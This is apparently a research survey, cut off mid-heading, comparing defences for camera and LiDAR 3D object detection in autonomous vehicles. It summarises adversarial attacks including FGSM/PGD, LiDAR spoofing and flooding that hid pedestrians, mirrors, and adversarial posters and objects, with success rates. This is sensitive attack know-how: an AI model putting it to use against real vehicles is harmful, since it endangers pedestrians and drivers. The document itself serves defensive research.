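# Defending 3D perception in autonomous vehicles: feature-level defences compared with input preprocessing, adversarial training and adversarial detection

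## How a car perceives in 3D and where a defence can act

3D perception estimates the position, size, heading and class of the objects around a vehicle from sensor data, usually from cameras and LiDAR (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses). In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey), Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) divide the self-driving process into perception, planning and control. Perception produces a list of objects, planning predicts their motion and picks a path, and control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Planning relies on this list being correct, so the car does not allow for a pedestrian who is missing from it.

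Autonomous vehicles perceive their surroundings with neural networks, which can make serious errors when someone deliberately alters the sensor data or the scene in front of the sensors. Such an alteration is called an adversarial attack. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on two older LiDAR detectors and two recent ones, and found the recent ones just as vulnerable. An error in the network's output does not always lead to an accident. In *SoK*, a survey, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that an error matters only if it remains after the system combines data from other sensors and completes the later stages of processing, and if it changes what the vehicle does.

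### One frame, from sensors to boxes

A 3D detector outputs a list of boxes. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, write each box as

$$B = [x_c, y_c, z_c, l, w, h, \theta, \text{class}]$$

with the centre, then the length, width and height, then the heading on the ground plane, then a label such as "car" or "cyclist". Some datasets also ask for the object's speed.

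Most of the work on defences for bird's-eye-view models uses nuScenes, a public dataset recorded by a car with cameras and a LiDAR. According to Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, the car carried six cameras of 1600 × 900 pixels and a LiDAR with 32 beams that turned 20 times a second. The LiDAR measured up to 1.4 million points a second, so each turn produced a point cloud of at most 70,000 points. The images record colour and texture, and the point cloud supplies the distances they lack, accurate to about 2 cm. The point cloud thins out quickly with distance, since an object 3 metres away can collect 12,000 points but one at 80 metres collects a hundred at best.

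Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, describe a detector that uses both sensors, and one frame passes through it as follows.

The camera images first go through a backbone, the large part of the network that turns sensor data into feature maps. Here each image is shrunk to 448 × 800 pixels and becomes a feature map of 112 × 200 cells, each holding a long list of numbers that describe its patch of the image. These cells have positions in the image but not yet in 3D, so the network estimates a depth for each one by choosing among distance bins, then uses the known position of each camera to place the features in a 3D grid around the car. Collapsing the height dimension gives a top-down grid of the ground, called the bird's-eye-view (BEV) features. This projection comes from Lift-Splat-Shoot (LSS), a 2020 model by Philion and Fidler. Its weakness is that errors in the estimated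 depth put features on the wrong patch of road. BEVFormer, a camera model that appears in many defence papers, works in the opposite direction, starting from the cells on the ground and fetching matching image features for each.

The network processes the point cloud separately. It sorts the points into small cubes (voxels) or upright columns (pillars), and a second backbone turns these into BEV features on the same ground grid, without having to estimate depth. Papers on LiDAR detectors often divide this process into an encoder that sorts the points, a backbone, and a "neck" that merges feature maps of different scales.

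The two top-down grids now line up cell by cell. A fusion module stacks them, mixes them with a small convolution, and multiplies each channel (each position in a cell's list of numbers) by a learned weight. The detection head, the last part of the network, turns the fused grid into boxes, each with a class and a confidence.

In the strongest version that Liang and colleagues tested, the camera route alone scored 22.7 mAP (an accuracy score out of 100, explained below), LiDAR alone 64.9 and the two together 67.9. Those are 2022 figures, and Chandorkar and colleagues list a LiDAR-only detector at 70.5 on the same dataset, but the lopsidedness is worth remembering. A fusion model that leans this heavily on LiDAR has less to lose from an attack on its cameras. (A different group, Liu and colleagues, also published a model named BEVFusion in 2022. Papers on defences use both.)

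### Early, intermediate and late fusion

BEVFusion combines camera and lidar data at the feature-map stage, which Mao and colleagues call intermediate fusion. The network can learn from rich descriptions of both kinds of data, but it must align features that come from very different viewpoints.

Early fusion happens before the main detector runs. A typical method labels each image pixel as road, car, person and so on, copies the labels onto the LiDAR points that fall on those pixels, and passes the labelled point cloud to an ordinary LiDAR detector. This works with many existing detectors, but it needs precise calibration between the sensors, and the image step must finish before the LiDAR step starts.

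In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and the system combines only their final boxes. Khan and colleagues describe the usual rule, which projects the LiDAR box into the image and matches it to a camera box if the two overlap by more than a set amount. Late fusion is modular and needs little computation, but it discards everything the networks computed before the final boxes.

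Khan and colleagues argue against relying on a second sensor as a defence in itself, because an attacker can also target whatever rule reconciles the sensors. Liang and colleagues found a simpler problem in older fusion models. Many of these models used LiDAR points to look up the matching image features, so without those points they produced nothing useful, however good the images were.

### Adversarial examples, FGSM and PGD

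Training a network means adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L$, a number that measures how far the output $f_\theta(x)$ for an input $x$ lies from the correct label $y$. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The result, an adversarial example, solves

$$\max_{x'} \; L(f_\theta(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

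The norm in the constraint is the largest change to any single value, so no pixel value can change by more than $\epsilon$. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the two standard ways to solve this problem approximately.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does it in one step. For a small change $\delta$, the loss rises by roughly $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$, which is a sum over pixels of each pixel's gradient times its change. Since every pixel has the same allowance, the sum is largest when each one uses its whole allowance in the direction of its own gradient:

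$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

That approximation holds only close to $x$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many shorter steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ pulls any value that has strayed past the limit back inside it.

These attacks change the image very little. In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) attacked camera models by changing each pixel by at most 1, 2 or 4 brightness levels out of 255, using 5, 10 and 15 steps for PGD. Averaged over the three strengths, FGSM lowered BEVFormer's detection score (NDS, defined below) from 51.8 to 30.1, and PGD lowered it to 28.2.

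A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier, so the attacker also has to choose which errors to optimise for. Two papers that both report "PGD" may therefore have run rather different attacks. For models that mark vehicles on the ground grid, Zhuo and colleagues used a loss that pushed predictions off the real vehicles, and their PGD version added a term that encouraged phantom vehicles on empty ground.

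The same mathematics can be applied to point clouds, using coordinates instead of pixel values, but it suits them less well. Chandorkar and colleagues note that sorting points into voxels or pillars blocks the gradient and often filters out small noise in individual points, so attacks made for LiDAR shift, add or delete points in a more organised way. If a LiDAR defence has been tested only against plain FGSM or PGD, the test was probably easy.

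How much the attacker knows matters as much as the method of attack. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker has at most the model's outputs. Yan and Yin divide black-box attacks into those that use the model's confidence scores, those that use only its final decisions, and transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the example on another model and tries it on the target. A grey-box attacker knows part of the defended system. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence.

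These labels are easy to misread because an attack can be white-box against a detector but only grey-box against the defended system. This happens when a researcher puts a filter in front of a detector, computes the attack from the detector's gradients alone, without accounting for the filter, and then runs the attacked images through both.

### Measures and datasets

Any score for a detector starts from a rule for when a predicted box counts as a hit. The older rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the predicted and the true box share divided by the volume that they cover together. It runs from 0 to 1. KITTI, the pioneering driving dataset, asks for 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. IoU is harsh on small things: a box for a pedestrian that is slightly out of place may not touch the true box at all. For this reason Caesar and colleagues had nuScenes compare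 the distance between the two centres on the ground instead. (IoU also appears as a score in its own right for BEV segmentation, the task of marking which cells of the ground grid a vehicle occupies. There it counts cells.)

Each box has a confidence score. With a lower confidence cut-off, the detector finds more real objects (higher recall) but also lets in more false ones (lower precision). Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the classes and, in nuScenes, also over four matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

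The nuScenes detection score, NDS, adds the quality of the boxes:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big(1 - \min(1, e_i)\big)\Big].$$

The five $e_i$ are average errors of position, size, heading, speed and attribute (such as whether a person is sitting or standing). In the original 2019 paper, the LiDAR detector PointPillars had an mAP of 0.305 and errors of 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37. The five brackets add up to 3.00 and five times the mAP is 1.525, so the NDS, a tenth of their sum, is 45.3%.

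The error terms in NDS cover only objects that the detector found, so NDS falls less than mAP when objects vanish. When Liang and colleagues deleted the LiDAR points of randomly chosen objects, one LiDAR detector's mAP fell by nearly half, from 64.9 to 34.6, while its NDS fell by less than a quarter, from 69.9 to 53.6. The deletion simulated a malfunction, but an attack that hides objects would affect the scores in the same way. Missing a car just ahead also lowers both scores about as much as missing one far away, a weakness that Mao and colleagues stress.

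Clean accuracy is any of these scores measured on unattacked data, and it shows how much a defence reduces normal performance. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim. Chandorkar and colleagues found that existing studies inflate this rate by including objects that the detector had missed even before the attack. Chandorkar and colleagues exclude those objects, and count an attack as successful when the detector predicts the wrong class or its confidence drops below 0.15. Success rates from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers use the same counting rules.

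Three datasets supply nearly all the numbers:

- KITTI (2012) has about 15,000 LiDAR scans from Germany, recorded by day in good weather, with labels only for objects in the front camera's view.
- nuScenes (2019) has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, with labels all around the car; its validation part, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes it, comprises 150 scenes and 6,019 labelled moments.
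- The Waymo Open dataset has about 230,000 scans from the United States and 12 million labelled boxes, far more than the other two.

### Four places for a defence

On the route from sensor to box there are four places where somebody can intervene, and each defines a family of defences.

| Place | Family | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Between the sensors and the backbone | Input preprocessing | A filter, a transformation or a reconstruction alters the images or the point cloud. If a learned model removes the adversarial part, the name is purification. |
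| In the network's parameters, before the car drives | Adversarial training | The developer trains the network on attacked examples with correct labels. |
| Between the backbone and the detection head | Feature-level defence | An added module corrects or checks the feature map. |
| Beside the detector | Adversarial detection | A separate test decides whether an input or an object is probably the product of an attack. |

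The other families of defence try to produce correct boxes despite the attack. Adversarial detection only raises an alarm, which does not correct the boxes, so another part of the car has to decide how to respond.

The third row covers more than one place to act, and the choice can matter a great deal. Zhuo and colleagues corrupted the input to LSS with noise and tried the repair at three points. Repairing the image features, before the projection to the ground, gave an IoU of 16.4, compared with 31.6 for the BEV features and 18.7 for the finished output. They attribute this to image features shifting too much with noise and the car's own motion, and to the output having already lost the detail that a repair needs. The test used random noise on one model, so it only hints at what would happen under adversarial attack.

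Other papers classify defences differently. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, uses only two classes, robust training and robust inference, and puts point-cloud purification in the same class as tests for physically impossible shadows. *APC* (2026), which deals with recognising single objects from point clouds, separates input-level from model-level defences. Neither scheme has a class for defences that act on feature maps.

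The four families are defined by two different criteria, where a defence acts and how it was trained, so some defences fit more than one. The *RESBev* module of Zhuo and colleagues repairs BEV features without changing the backbone, which makes it a feature-level defence. But its training data included images attacked with FGSM and PGD, so it has also undergone something very like adversarial training. *APC* does the same one stage earlier, with a small network that learns from attacked examples how to alter the point cloud to counter an attack. Classifying defences by where they act while the car is driving makes *RESBev* feature-level and *APC* preprocessing. A good score against PGD still means less if the module was trained on PGD attacks.

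That rule does not settle how to classify every defence. A detector can take the feature map as its input instead of the raw data, which makes it a feature-level defence as well as adversarial detection, since it examines features to decide whether to raise an alarm.

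## Attacks on 3D perception

A defence can use only the sensor data, so the most useful way to sort attacks is by how they appear in those data. An attack may scatter noise over the input, add points where no laser beam could have placed them, or present a real surface that the sensors record correctly. Duration also matters, because a tracker, the software that links detections from one frame to the next, can bridge short gaps in detection. According to Wang, He and colleagues (2025) in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, a driving system will also probably dismiss as sensor noise an object that appears in only one or two frames.

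Published attacks on a single car fall into five classes. (Cars that exchange feature maps can also receive false ones from an attacker.)

### Small digital changes

FGSM and PGD belong to this class. The attacker needs either the model's gradients or a similar model to practise on, and must be able to alter the data after the sensor records them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, call such pixel-by-pixel changes infeasible as a physical attack. The evidence on these attacks comes from recorded datasets.

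An attack on an image adds faint noise to every pixel, and the attacker usually computes new noise for each frame. Attacks on point clouds can leave more evidence for a defence to use. A LiDAR sends each beam in a known direction and measures only the distance, so interference with a real sensor moves a point towards the car or away from it. An attacker who edits stored coordinates can also move points sideways, to places where no beam went, although small sideways shifts may still pass for measurement error.

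### LiDAR spoofing

A LiDAR measures distance by timing the echo of its own laser pulse. If it mistakes light from another laser for that echo, it records a point in the right direction but at the wrong distance. An attacker who causes many such errors in each frame can add a false object, or displace the points of a real one until the detector misses it.

Early work concentrated on false objects. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to make Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, report an obstacle about 5 metres ahead. Injecting points alone failed, probably because their laser covered only 8 degrees of the view, too little for a nearby vehicle. They then assumed white-box access to Apollo's detector and searched for point patterns that it would mistake for an obstacle. Ordinary optimisation often got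 stuck in poor solutions and succeeded in 30% of cases, but a wider search raised this to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacles made a moving car brake hard and kept another from leaving a traffic light.

Later attackers did not need access to the perception model. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine LiDARs. On the VLP-16, which nearly all earlier studies had used, they injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees. A real vehicle close ahead produces about 2,000 points, so they could reproduce its whole visible surface, with errors of about 10 cm within a frame and 35 cm between frames. A defence that expects false objects to be sparse would miss this fake vehicle, although the jitter between frames would still be a sign of spoofing.

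### What newer LiDARs changed

The VLP-16 was the only LiDAR in those measurements on which an attacker could draw a chosen shape. Manufacturers added features to newer LiDARs to stop sensors on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. Timing randomisation varies when each pulse leaves, so an attacker cannot predict when to send a fake echo. Pulse fingerprinting gives the pulses a recognisable pattern, and the sensor rejects echoes that lack it.

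Sato and colleagues modelled both features mathematically from their bench measurements and ran the resulting attacks on a recorded scene, so the following success rates were not measured on the road. Without randomisation, the false vehicle fooled five detectors trained on KITTI in 80% to 100% of cases. With the levels of randomisation found in five newer LiDARs, the average success rates fell to between 16% and 34%.

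The success rate of false-object attacks depended heavily on the detector's training data. It fell to 16% against PointPillars trained on Waymo but stayed at 100% against the same network trained on nuScenes, because that version had learned to report a car from as few as 10 scattered points. This also made it harder to hide a car from that version. Most defences for bird's-eye-view models use nuScenes, so their results for false objects may not carry over to detectors trained on other data. Fingerprinting lowered the success rate of false-object attacks by only 3% on average.

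Removing an object takes less precision, because an attacker can flood the sensor with pulses without knowing its timing. This scatters the real points to random distances. Sato and colleagues simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary one. When the flooding began 18 metres or more before the obstacle, the car crashed in all ten trials, even with a LiDAR that had timing randomisation. It never crashed with the fingerprinting LiDAR. Detectors using that LiDAR still missed the obstacle in up to 32% of cases, but probably too rarely to defeat the tracker.

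In 2025 Sato, Suzuki and colleagues overcame that protection in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, using an adaptive version of the attack that relies on partial (grey-box) knowledge of the sensor's scan timing. In the laboratory, it removed 96% of the points in the attacked area from one fingerprinting LiDAR and all of them from another. Outdoors, it hid a parked car from Apollo's detector with 98% success for over 15 seconds.

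They then tried both versions on a private test road, where a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR drove towards a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h and the attack began from as far as 110 metres away. Plain flooding hid the pedestrian from a LiDAR with timing randomisation at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, the braking distance at 60 km/h. At that speed, the adaptive attack on a fingerprinting LiDAR succeeded every time beyond 40 metres, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. That last figure is hard to interpret because the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that range even without an attack.

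Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle controlled by the driving software Autoware. The vehicle hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h and, in a separate test, stopped for a wall that did not exist. No other class of attack has a demonstration this complete. But the vehicle used an older LiDAR and detected objects by grouping nearby points, without a neural network, so the crash is weak evidence of how a modern detector would perform under the same attack.

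According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, a removal attack can cause a collision only if it also persists over many frames, works at close range and targets a car that trusts its LiDAR more than its other sensors.

Flooding is easy to notice but harder to repair. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the attacked area as nearly random noise, with no structure from which to recover the scene. A filter that deletes the noise leaves an empty space where the pedestrian was. The paper also calls the false points statistically indistinguishable from real ones, whereas Sato and colleagues expect an alarm to be easy to build, for instance by measuring how random the points are. These claims can both be right if the paper's applies to single points and Sato and colleagues' applies to whole regions.

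Stronger fingerprints would help, but eye safety limits the laser's total power. Sato and colleagues estimate that splitting each measurement into *N* pulses divides the sensor's range by about √*N*, so four pulses would halve it. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a prototype chip that also checks the strength of returning pulses. With a pedestrian 40 metres away, 73% of the chip's measurements survived a spoofing attack with the check, and none survived without it. The researchers applied the check to recorded data afterwards, so the chip has not yet done this live.

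The older conclusion still holds for attacks that inject exact shapes. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack on the car's estimate of its own position that requires a known scan pattern, and it recommends LiDARs with pulse randomisation as a countermeasure.

### Physical objects

An attacker can place an adversarial object in the scene, which requires no laser or aiming. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) computed the shape of an object that hides a car from LiDAR detectors when placed on its roof. It had a success rate of 80% against the detectors of the time. The attacker needs access to the car and some way of testing shapes against a detector. The LiDAR points come from a real surface, so their geometry is correct, and the effect can last as long as the object stays in place.

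Mirrors alter a LiDAR's measurements directly, so the attacker does not need to know the detector. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that flat mirrors can add objects to a LiDAR's point cloud or remove them by redirecting its beams. An added object has the shape of something real but appears in the wrong place. In controlled real-world experiments and simulation, the mirrors disrupted Autoware's object detection and led to hazardous driving. Timing randomisation and fingerprinting cannot reject the returning light because it comes from the LiDAR itself.

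An object can also disturb the detection of a car it does not touch. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, placed a patterned object beside vehicles in nuScenes images and attacked camera models with white-box access. They used a plain grey cylinder as a control to separate the effect of the pattern from that of blocking the view. The cylinder lowered BEVFormer's mAP from 37.0 to 35.2, and the adversarial object lowered it to 21.0. For BEVDet, an older camera model that also builds BEV features, mAP fell from 30.9 to 27.5 with the cylinder and to 16.0 with the adversarial object.

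The adversarial object keeps its shape and position across cameras and frames, so a consistency check would not flag it. Li and colleagues ran only a small physical test. They show examples in which a real object displaced a nearby car's bounding box or produced a second, false one, but they give no success rate.

### Patches, posters and camouflage

Attacks on cameras can be much cheaper because they need only a printed pattern. A patch on a vehicle can hide it from a camera-based model, and camouflage such as BEVCA extends the pattern over the vehicle's surface. Both require access to the vehicle, and usually to the model or a similar one.

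However, many published patches would not work once printed. Zhu and colleagues first optimised a new patch for every object in every frame, which an attacker could not do on a road. These patches, each covering 10% of an object's box, cut BEVFormer's mAP from 37.0 to 2.1. A single patch for each object category, which an attacker could print, still cut it to 8.1. When they kept the patches fixed on objects throughout a scene, BEVFormer's NDS fell from 47.9 to 29.0. They ran all of these tests digitally.

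An attacker can place a poster on the road without access to any vehicle. Wang and colleagues developed AdvRoad, which generates posters that look like road surface but make camera models report a vehicle. They tested six versions of three BEV models with posters 7 to 10 metres away, and counted an attack as successful if the model reported a false vehicle within 2 metres of the poster. The success rate ranged from 37% to 63%. Even a flat photograph of a real car worked 45% of the time on one model.

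A printed poster succeeded in 49% of frames outdoors in sunlight, 28% outdoors in shade and 20% indoors. These tests used a detector that Wang and colleagues had trained for their own camera, so the figures do not describe a commercial system. They also trained models on the posters. This cut the success rate of an earlier attack with a single fixed poster to below 2%, but AdvRoad, which can produce many different posters, still succeeded about 20% of the time.

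A poster or patch is a real surface, so a camera records it for as long as it stays in view. A LiDAR records flat road where the camera detects a false vehicle, and it still records the vehicle behind a patch. A car with both sensors can therefore find evidence of the attack by comparing their data.

### Camera and LiDAR together

Attacks on both sensors remove that evidence. The best-known example is MSF-ADV, which Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They optimised the shape of an ordinary-looking road object, such as a traffic cone, to alter both the image and the point cloud. The attack hid the object from the tested fusion systems in over 90% of cases, and in simulation the car crashed into the object every time. They also 3D-printed objects and recorded them with real sensors, but the crashes occurred only in simulation.

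The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the perception system, at least while designing the object. The object then gives almost no sign of an attack, because it is a real, stationary surface and the camera and LiDAR data are consistent with each other. Frustum attacks achieve similar consistency by using lasers to place false LiDAR points where they match the camera image.

Evidence on this class of attack is still limited. Khan and colleagues surveyed 48 attack studies and found that most target a single sensor and few include long or realistic road tests. Their own attack, which combines infrared light aimed at the camera with LiDAR spoofing, has only been simulated digitally.

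### Which models are weakest

Zhu and colleagues published the first broad comparison of camera and fusion models in 2023, though the models they tested are now old. They attacked seven detectors on nuScenes, four that used BEV features from the cameras and three that did not. The BEV models were more robust to blur and other ordinary image faults but generally less robust to attacks. BEVFormer had the highest clean mAP of the camera models, 37.0, but a PGD attack that changed each pixel by at most one brightness level reduced it to 6.3, which was among the lowest scores.

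To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues compared BEVFormer with DETR3D, a similar model without BEV features. The attack disturbed the image features of both models by nearly the same amount, so the difference had to arise later in the model. BEVFormer's BEV features showed strong activity over empty ground, which produced many false objects. This explanation is plausible and gives a good reason to defend the BEV features, but it is based on only one pair of models.

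BEVFormer did better than DETR3D when a patch had to work across a whole scene, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its use of features from earlier frames. Results from two later attacks, AdvRoad and SABER, are consistent with this explanation. BEVFormer and BEVDet4D, which both use earlier frames, resisted them better than BEVDet, which does not. However, these models date from 2021 and 2022, and the later studies don't show how well newer camera models resist the attacks.

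Fusion models lost far less accuracy to attacks on images. The largest printable patches reduced the score of BEVFusion (the version by Liu and colleagues) from 68.5 to 61.4 mAP. When Zhu and colleagues attacked images and points together, BEVFusion tended to be more vulnerable than TransFusion, a fusion model that makes its initial predictions from LiDAR alone. But BEVFusion was more robust than TransFusion when they attacked only the points.

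More recently, Chandorkar and colleagues compared four LiDAR detectors. Two sort points into voxels and two use pillars, and each pair has an older and a recent model. The table shows the share of its clean average precision for cars that each detector lost on nuScenes.

| Detector | Points shifted | Points added | Points deleted | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (voxels, older) | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% | none |
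| FocalFormer3D (voxels, recent) | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 0.3% |
| PointPillars (pillars, older) | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% | none |
| PillarNeSt (pillars, recent) | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% | none |

Voxel-based models depend on fine geometric detail, so they are most vulnerable to shifted points. Pillar-based models represent that detail more coarsely but are vulnerable to added points. A defence that works for one type may therefore not address the other's weakness.

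On these figures, the recent models look somewhat better against the worst attack for their type. The improvement disappears for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. For these groups, FocalFormer3D lost 81.5% to shifted points and the older CenterPoint lost 85.8%, while PillarNeSt lost 54.8% to added points and the older PointPillars lost 36.5%. On Waymo, both voxel models lost about 90% to shifted points even for cars. Chandorkar and colleagues' conclusion that newer detectors are no safer holds best for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the road users a car is most likely to kill in a collision.

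Most errors were missed objects, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues saw in BEVFormer. Being close to the car did little to protect objects from shifted points, even though nearby objects have many points.

The black-box attack had almost no effect, but it was only one method. Laser flooding also requires no knowledge of the detector, and it hid a pedestrian on a test road.

### Traces left by each class

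| Attack class | Trace in the data |
|---|---|
| Small digital changes | Faint noise, usually different in every frame; in point clouds, possibly points that no beam could have produced |
| LiDAR spoofing | For a false object, a shape that jitters between frames, or scattered points on newer LiDARs; for a removed object, a region of random points |
| Physical objects | A real surface, steady over frames; with mirrors, a real shape in the wrong place |
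| Patches, posters and camouflage | A real surface in the image that the LiDAR data contradict |
| Camera and LiDAR together | With a physical object, a real surface on which both sensors agree; with lasers, false points that match the image |

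## Cleaning the sensor data before the model (input preprocessing)

Input preprocessing does not change the detector, so it is attractive to anyone who has already trained and tested one. Its effectiveness depends on how an attack alters the sensor data. A short formula can pick out faint noise and stray points because they differ from the surrounding data. But a piece of cardboard beside a car produces ordinary sensor data, and removing that data requires information about what the car should look like.

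### Simple filters for images

The oldest methods come from research on image classifiers. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) dates JPEG compression as a defence to 2016, and smoothing filters and reduced colour depth to 2017.

JPEG compression cuts an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily. Adversarial noise that changes pixels by one or two brightness levels often consists largely of fine patterns, so the rounding erases part of it. Smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the average or median of the pixels around it, has a similar effect.

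Such filters remove only some of the noise, as reducing the number of brightness levels shows. With 32 levels instead of 256, all values from 96 to 103 become the same, so an attacker's change from 100 to 102 disappears. But a change from 103 to 105 crosses into the next group, and the filter enlarges it from 2 of the original levels to 8.

A printed patch or a camouflage such as BEVCA covers far more pixels than a smoothing filter processes at once. Neighbouring pixels in the pattern have similar values, so most of it survives smoothing. Attackers also have to design printed patterns to withstand some blur and changing light. Stronger smoothing would eventually destroy the pattern, but it would also erase pedestrians who are only a few pixels wide in the image.

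### Sampling, rotation and outlier removal

The simplest filters for point clouds are random. Random sampling deletes points at random, and random rotation turns the whole cloud before it reaches the detector. Both disrupt attacks that depend on exact coordinates. Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, cite a survey in which rotation was on average the strongest geometric defence, ahead of flipping and scaling, but only against attackers who did not plan for it. Zhang, Hou and Yuan likewise found that simple transformations helped little once the attacker knew about them.

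A more basic flaw of random sampling is that it deletes real and false points at the same rate. In *Depth Priors-informed Purification Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested it on vehicles that an attacker had hidden with boards. Deleting half the points restored detection of only 2% of the vehicles.

Statistical outlier removal is more selective. For each point $p_i$ it computes $\bar d_i$, the mean distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours. It then takes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of these values over the whole cloud, and drops the point if

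$$\bar d_i > \mu + \alpha\sigma .$$

The user chooses $k$ and the multiple $\alpha$. Suppose $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, and a LiDAR has recorded five points 10 cm apart on a real surface, and one stray point 60 cm beyond the last.

| Position (cm) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 (stray) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to 2 nearest (cm) | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 65 |

Here $\mu$ is 20.8 and $\sigma$ is 19.9, so the limit is 40.7 cm. The filter removes the stray point, at 65 cm, and keeps the others.

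Now suppose that the attacker places three false points close together instead of one.

| Position (cm) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 (false) | 105 (false) | 110 (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to 2 nearest (cm) | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

The mean falls to 10.0 and the standard deviation to 3.3, which gives a limit of 13.3 cm. All three false points are well within it, and the filter deletes the two ends of the real surface. Setting $\alpha$ to 2 would keep the ends, but the false points would still pass.

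The rule measures only how isolated a point is, so it works against scattered noise but not against dense false objects. The false vehicles that Sato and colleagues could inject into an older LiDAR had as many points as a real car, so the rule would not remove them.

### Repairing single objects

Most learned methods for cleaning point clouds were first developed to classify single objects, such as a guitar or an aeroplane, from small clouds that contain nothing else. *APC* compares several defences under the same conditions, with 1,024 points per object, on two datasets. ModelNet40 consists of clean synthetic shapes, and ScanObjectNN contains real scans with noise and missing parts. The table gives the accuracy of PointNet, an old but widely used classifier, averaged over eleven attacks on ModelNet40 and seven on ScanObjectNN.

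| Defence | ModelNet40, attacked | ModelNet40, clean | ScanObjectNN, attacked | ScanObjectNN, clean | Time per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 87.6% | 9.4% | 80.4% | |
| Random sampling | 55.7% | 86.1% | 61.2% | 78.3% | |
| Outlier removal | 65.8% | 86.3% | 69.4% | 79.7% | |
| DUP-Net | 72.3% | 85.5% | 71.6% | 79.1% | 0.3 s |
| IF-Defense | 80.6% | 84.8% | 42.2% | 43.3% | 3.2 s |
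| APC | 84.7% | 86.6% | 76.1% | 80.6% | 0.002 s |

Results for outlier removal varied widely around the average, depending on the attack. It restored accuracy to about 85% against several attacks that shift points without regard to their neighbours. Against HiT, an attack that hides its changes in the most intricate parts of a shape, accuracy reached only 16.7%. Outlier removal barely helped against an attack that deletes important points (38.6%, compared with 36.1% without it), because there were no false points to remove.

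DUP-Net (2019) removes outliers, then uses a network to add new points and restore lost detail. IF-Defense (2020) uses a network to estimate the object's surface, then moves the points step by step to fit it, which takes several seconds. On the real scans in ScanObjectNN, IF-Defense did worse than plain outlier removal and nearly halved accuracy on clean scans, probably because real scans are full of holes, so the estimated surface is often wrong. A car's LiDAR also captures only one side of an object, so this failure matters more for driving than the good result on synthetic shapes.

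The newest method in the table, APC (2026), computes a small correction for every point. Its network looks at each point's nearest neighbours, combines what it finds with a description of the whole shape, and outputs a displacement $C$. The cleaned cloud is

$$\tilde{x} = x' + C,$$

where $x'$ is the attacked cloud. The network learns from pairs of clean and attacked versions of the same object. Part of its training loss penalises any distance between the cleaned points and the clean shape. Another part compares the features that the classifier computes from the two, so the correction also has to preserve what the classifier uses. Outlier removal runs first in this case too.

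APC was trained on only three of the eleven ModelNet40 attacks. Its accuracy against the other eight ranged from 81.5% to 86.7%, so the defence generalised beyond the attacks used in training. But the attacker had white-box access only to the classifier, and *APC* reports no attack computed through the purifier.

The same purifier can also protect a classifier it wasn't trained with, though less reliably than *APC* suggests. In four of six pairings on ModelNet40, accuracy was slightly higher than with IF-Defense. In the other two, where a purifier trained with a different classifier protected PointNet, accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 80.6% for IF-Defense.

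### From one object to a whole street

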